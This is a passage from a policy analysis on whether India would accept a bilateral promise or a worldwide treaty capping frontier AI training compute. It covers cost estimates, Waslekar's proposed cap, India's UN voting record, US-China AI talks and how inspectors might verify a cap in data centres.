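
(45 − 130d) − (40 − 190d) = 5 + 60d,

which is positive whatever d is. At an 11 per cent risk the gap is about 12, more than a quarter of the value of access, and Washington would have to fill it with something else.

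The main obstacle to any deal is that India already gets most of what Washington could offer. It can buy American chips and belongs to Pax Silica, American companies are building data centres there, and CERT-In has Mythos. Participants selected for the American AI exports programme also get faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). None of these benefits depends on India staying below the frontier.

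Clare and colleagues make the general point that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. To have something to trade for an Indian promise to forgo frontier AI, Washington would first have to withdraw things it now provides and then offer to return them. That would immediately hurt American companies and make Chinese models more attractive to Indians.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends helping foreign partners get useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". If good American products are cheap and reliable, fewer governments will want to pay for their own frontier models. This approach requires no signed agreement, so an opposition party would have no concession to attack. India would remain free to change its mind, which suits India but would not satisfy people who want a firm limit on the number of frontier developers.

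### The best case for a promise

An Indian government might still accept if racing looked ruinous and the promise cost it almost nothing.

The cost of racing could get there quickly. At the IndiaAI Mission's prices, chip time for a training run on the scale of the largest models of 2025 would cost about ₹4,900 crore. Suppose that frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and that computing halves in price every two years. By 2028 one run would cost

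₹4,900 crore × 5³ ÷ 2^1.5 ≈ ₹2.2 lakh crore,

or around $22 billion, more than a quarter of India's annual defence budget. The following year's run would cost over three times as much. A finance minister might be glad of a respectable reason not to try.

A frontier project could also bring new dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to sabotage rival AI projects they find threatening, starting with spying and cyberattacks. It is mainly about the United States and China, and an Indian project would have to get much closer to the frontier before Beijing felt threatened. If it did, China, a hostile neighbour with good hackers, would have another reason to attack. India might also decide that frontier AI was too dangerous for more countries to build, though Indian officials have rarely given safety as a reason for holding back.

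The promise would be cheapest if it set a limit that India wouldn't reach for years. Take a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the outside estimates for the largest models of 2025. That is roughly 1,400 times the compute used for Sarvam 105B. Even if Indian developers increased their largest run fivefold every year, they would need

log 1,400 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4.5 years

to get there, which takes them to the middle of 2030. Until then India could keep its engineers and clusters and train every model it has announced. In the worked example, India would still have its programme, so any reduction in the risk of a cut-off would make the promise worthwhile.

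Good exit terms would make such an offer easier for India to accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term, a new organisation to work out when developers could safely do more, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke assumes a treaty between NATO members and China, but the reasoning also applies to India. Governments change their minds about AI faster than about most things, and they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them no way out. Finke suggests four months' notice because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. India would need much longer to catch up after leaving, so it should care more about keeping a trained team than about the notice period.

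The offer most likely to succeed would therefore last until about 2030 and let India keep training models below the limit. CERT-In would get early access to new American models, Indian users would get six months' notice of any withdrawal, and an Indian data centre would hold an older model for emergencies. Indian engineers would work in a joint laboratory. India's promise to forgo frontier AI would lapse if the Americans broke their commitments.

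The form of an offer might matter as much as its contents. India could announce the limit as its own policy, as it did with nuclear testing, while Washington separately announced the access. Both governments could then deny making a trade.

India would be agreeing not to build frontier AI, which it couldn't yet do and probably wouldn't have done during the agreement. The United States would gain a precedent, some experience of inspecting Indian data centres and perhaps a slower start to any Indian effort to reach the frontier. Washington might decide that these gains, though real, don't justify a binding guarantee that Congress has to pass and a future president has to respect.

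The harder negotiation would come at renewal, when the limit was about to affect Indian developers. India would want a much better offer if it still had engineers who could train a larger model, and would have little to bargain with if it had let them leave. An Indian government that signed the first promise would therefore have a strong reason to keep those engineers until then.

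## Would India accept a limit that bound every country?

A worldwide limit would bind China too, whereas a promise to Washington would hold India back while China kept building. An Indian analyst has proposed a worldwide limit in some detail. The Indian government has never endorsed a limit on training AI models, and there is no public sign that anyone has asked it to. Its votes and statements on related questions give some idea of the terms it would want.

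### Waslekar's "inverse" NPT

Sundeep Waslekar, who runs the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wants India to rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". He proposed it in a May 2025 essay for NatStrat, a think tank led by Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser. Founding Fuel also published the essay, as *India's AI Gambit*. Under the agreement, no developer could use more than 10²⁸ FLOP to train a model or more than 10²¹ FLOP to run a finished one (inference). Experts would validate the limits and auditors would check that developers obeyed them. The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. Waslekar also proposes a shared international laboratory and regional centres.

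Waslekar calls his cap an inverse of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is the same for every country, but those with the most compute would reach it first, and the rest could keep expanding theirs until they caught up.

A cap would also weaken Sharma's main objection to an Indian frontier effort, which was that India would spend billions to stay two years behind. The largest training runs would stop growing, so India would be trying to reach a fixed level.

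### Would the cap ever bind India?

Waslekar wrote that his cap was 100,000 times what Indian language models then used, and that India would run short of capital, energy, hardware and talent before it reached the limit. Sarvam 105B, announced nine months later, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which cuts the margin to about 14,000. If Indian developers made their largest run five times bigger every year, they would reach the cap in

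log 14,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5.9 years,

or early 2032. A ten-year cap that began in 2026 could therefore bind India for the last four years of its term.

Cost would probably slow India down for the next few years, as Waslekar expects. At the IndiaAI Mission's price for an H100, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about ₹97,000 crore today, more than nine times the mission's whole budget. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost about ₹12,000 crore in 2032, which the government could afford. Waslekar therefore seems too relaxed about the longer term.

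The leading American companies would reach the cap much sooner. It is about 20 times the outside estimates for the largest models of 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the biggest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and would pass 10²⁸ in 2027. This is a rough guess because developers rarely publish the real figures, but the biggest runs were probably still below the cap in December 2026.

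The inference cap is harder to judge. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters could process

10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 billion tokens

before it used up 10²¹ FLOP. If the cap applied to a single task, no ordinary question would come near it. But ten thousand AI agents working on one problem would reach it after half a million tokens each. An Indian company could run a team like that on a downloaded model without training anything, so the inference cap might affect India years before the training cap did.

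A training cap as high as Waslekar's 10²⁸ FLOP would also do little for safety at first, and better methods would let developers train more capable models under it every year. People who fear frontier AI usually want a much lower cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with an executive council led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sarvam 105B would have fallen just within that limit, but a successor twice the size would have exceeded it. India could accept Waslekar's cap without changing any current plan, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the IndiaAI Mission's larger models almost immediately.

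### Who would refuse it

The United States would probably refuse such a limit first. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

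American companies may be less opposed to a limit than they were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had also scaled back development. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A cap that Chinese companies obeyed would address that worry, but American inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres to verify compliance.

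Beijing has a reason to like a cap on every country, because it would stop the Americans before it stopped Chinese companies, which are short of chips. But inspectors would learn how many chips China has and where they are, which Beijing has reason to dislike.

The proposed compute cap has made little headway in India, and even its author no longer leads with it. The executive summary of *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) omits the cap and recommends at least doubling India's 38,000 GPUs by 2028. *India's AI Gambit* also calls for a national security report on every AI model that Indians build or import. It suggests treating some abilities as totally unacceptable, such as helping users make biological weapons or behaving beyond human control. India could adopt those rules alone, whereas the cap needs American and Chinese consent.

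The same report describes researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as wary of letting safety worries slow the use of AI. Government guidelines from November 2025 list loss of control over AI as a risk. But according to Strategic Foresight Group's *India's AI Gambit*, when Waslekar's group presented the report, it was "probably the first time" that senior Indian policymakers had met to discuss the dangers of increasingly autonomous AI. The group has an interest in making that claim, but an Indian minister who wanted to propose a cap would still find few people at home already asking for one.

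### How India has voted

| Text | India's position |
|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | For |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | For, but abstained on two paragraphs |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Abstained |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse |
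| Documents from the military AI summits in The Hague and Seoul, 2023 and 2024 | Did not endorse |
| AI Impact Summit declaration, 2026 | Endorsed, as host |

None of these texts is legally binding. An Indian embassy's list shows 87 countries endorsing the AI Impact Summit declaration (February 2026), including the United States, China and Russia. The signatories say they will respect national sovereignty, and they use the word "voluntary" ten times in a fairly short document. On security, they mention companies' own voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", but they set no limit on any model.

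This isn't a full statement of what India wants. As host, India wanted both the United States and China to sign, but the United States had declined to sign the declaration from the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, so India couldn't ask for much.

In India's statement at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, insisted that the dialogue belonged at the UN. He also said that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). India is therefore unlikely to sign a limit that would prevent it from building that capacity.

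Xavier gives some reason to doubt India's enthusiasm for the UN. He describes India as a reluctant participant in UN-centred technology rules and sometimes an active opponent. He notes that it sided with China and Russia on some questions in the talks on a cybercrime convention. He expects India to set up small clubs for AI, as it did for solar energy. India may like the UN mainly as an alternative to rules that Washington and Beijing write between themselves.

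Military AI is the area where India has had to take positions on actual wording. India wants countries to deal with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Decisions there need consensus, so one country can block a rule. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN gave this preference as India's reason for abstaining from a vote that year.

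A year later India voted in favour, along with 155 other countries, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. India's diplomats thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate Indian concerns but still wanted the talks kept in the CCW, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025). The CCW meeting of November 2026 ended with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most countries favour a binding pact, but the United States and Russia are reluctant. India can therefore support the process with little risk that it will soon produce a treaty.

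India also backed the 2025 resolution on military AI, except for two paragraphs. India does not accept that human rights law, as distinct from the law of war, creates duties in armed conflict, according to *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN.

India's abstention on AI in nuclear command is odder, because it agrees with the main point. Its foreign secretary repeated in February 2026 that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons (News On AIR, 2026). But India's diplomats argued in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) that AI might also improve nuclear command systems and that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized". They could use the same argument against a cap on all large models, whatever their purpose.

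### The Secretary-General's deadline

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he did not call for a compute cap.

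India does not seem to have replied publicly by early December. Guterres's plan fits India's stated preference for the UN better than any rival plan, though India may object to the word "independent", since it usually wants governments to choose the experts. Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of compute. These resemble Waslekar's regional centres and would provide some of the capacity that India says must come first.

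### Rules made by two powers

Xavier writes that India used to complain of being excluded from the rooms where others wrote global rules, and that today "there are no rooms to join". He thinks a grand bargain between Washington and Beijing on matters such as data flows and chip supply would be New Delhi's "worst nightmare".

The two governments took a small step in that direction in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. They agreed to meet by November for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit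 brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same sentence he gave a much narrower version, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The narrower version might allow a drone that picks its own target, which the broader one would forbid. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Neither meeting produced a published limit on training, any inspections or an easing of American chip controls.

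Indian commentators disagree about how much to worry. Singh's column *US-China Thaw* (2026), whose headline describes India as "frozen out", treats the September summit as more show than achievement. Amitabh Mattoo, in Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026), calls joint rule by the two powers a "chimera" because he thinks they lack the similar goals, agreed spheres of influence and willing followers it would require. He fears a series of small American deals with China, each easy to justify, that together damage partners such as India.

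Mattoo's version fits the evidence better. Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 limits what India can build, and their rivalry has affected Indian data centres more than their cooperation has. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips that its companies can rent in overseas data centres. Indian suppliers that rent out spare GPUs may have to turn Chinese customers away.

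A deal between Washington and Beijing to cap their own AI training runs could still hurt India. They would soon want every other country to observe the cap, because a company elsewhere could otherwise overtake them both, and Washington could make chip sales depend on compliance. The cap might be the same for everyone, but India would have had no part in choosing it.

### Inspectors in Indian data centres

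Inspectors checking a cap would probably begin with a register of advanced chips. Each government would report how many its companies held and where, and inspectors would compare these reports with the sales records of the few firms that make such chips. They would then visit large data centres to count the machines and see how they were connected. At the biggest sites they might also study records of past training runs, or rerun part of one to see whether the developer had described it honestly.

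How much of this India would face depends on the cap. An H100 running all year at a realistic speed performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations, so the number of chips that could reach a cap of C in a year is

C ÷ (1.26 × 10²²).

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s that could reach it in a year | Indian sites that large |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 790,000 | None |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | Yotta's planned GPUs, if in one cluster |
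| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | Also, just, the Emirati-funded supercomputer |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | Also Sarvam's cluster, and probably several others |

A developer could cheat by linking several sites or running for longer than a year, so inspectors would want to watch sites somewhat smaller than these. Even so, under Waslekar's cap they would have little reason to visit India in the next few years except to confirm its register. Under a cap of 10²⁵, they would visit regularly. American companies own many of the largest data centres, so some of the secrets at risk would belong to them.

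Registering the IndiaAI Mission's chips would be fairly easy, since the government already approves their suppliers and users. Privately owned chips would take more work, and the armed forces' chips would be the hardest to register. No Indian official seems to have said publicly whether India would accept a register or inspections.

India has let inspectors into chemical companies and civilian reactors, so it doesn't object to inspection itself, but it does object to any extension of it. Its diplomats told the UN in November 2025 that India recognises no nuclear safeguards duties beyond its two agreements with the IAEA. They had earlier rejected calls for countries outside the NPT to open all their nuclear plants, arguing that treaties bind only by "free consent" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) NUCLEAR WEAPONS Cluster*, 2025).

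India's nuclear deal, which allowed inspectors into civilian sites but not military ones, would be a poor model for a compute cap. The deal worked because Washington had given up on limiting India's arsenal. A cap on training would mean little if any government could exceed it inside a closed military base. If the cap were 10²⁸ FLOP, exempting military sites may not matter much, because 790,000 H100s would draw more than a gigawatt of power and satellites would almost certainly spot a site that size. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a military building could easily hide the chips, and India would have to trust China's armed forces or insist that every country open its military sites to inspectors.

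India's nuclear diplomats have made a good case for verification. In November 2025 they said that a moratorium on producing nuclear material for weapons would be voluntary, reversible and impossible to verify, and that they preferred a binding, irreversible and verifiable treaty. India gives up little by supporting that treaty while Pakistan blocks the talks, and it keeps its own moratorium on nuclear tests voluntary. The diplomats also supported a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament, but wanted governments to appoint its members and the group to work by consensus. India would probably ask for the same in AI, where a consensus rule would protect India and China equally from intrusive inspections.

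### Writing the treaty or receiving it

India changed its vote on autonomous weapons after the sponsors tried to meet its concerns, and it abstained on a nuclear command resolution whose central principle it shares. Influence over the wording seems to matter to India, though the resolutions were non-binding and India risked little by its votes. Such influence does not guarantee agreement, because India took part in the nuclear test ban negotiations for more than two years and still refused the resulting treaty.

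If India helped write an AI treaty, it would almost certainly insist that the limit be worldwide. In November 2026 India and Israel were the only countries to oppose a Pakistani-backed resolution on regional arms control, which passed 180 to two, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). India regards conventional arms control as a global issue, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024). A cap for South Asia alone would leave out China, the neighbour that matters most to India.

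India would also want a cap well above its own plans and a share of compute for developing countries. It would need to negotiate the review clause carefully. If changing the cap required consensus, India could stop others from lowering it in 2031, but the United States or China could stop India from raising it when Indian developers got close.

A treaty drafted by the United States and China might well set the same cap for every country too. Its details could still disadvantage India, for example by letting today's AI leaders keep running models they had already trained above the cap. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and India spent the following months objecting to a text whose main terms the two had already settled.

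India would have less freedom to stay outside an AI treaty than it had with the NPT, because it would soon need new American chips. It might decline to sign but announce that it would respect the cap anyway. To avoid having to choose between signing and staying out, India would have to propose a draft before the United States and China have one. If past growth continues, the largest training runs may already have passed Waslekar's cap by Guterres's deadline of November 2027.
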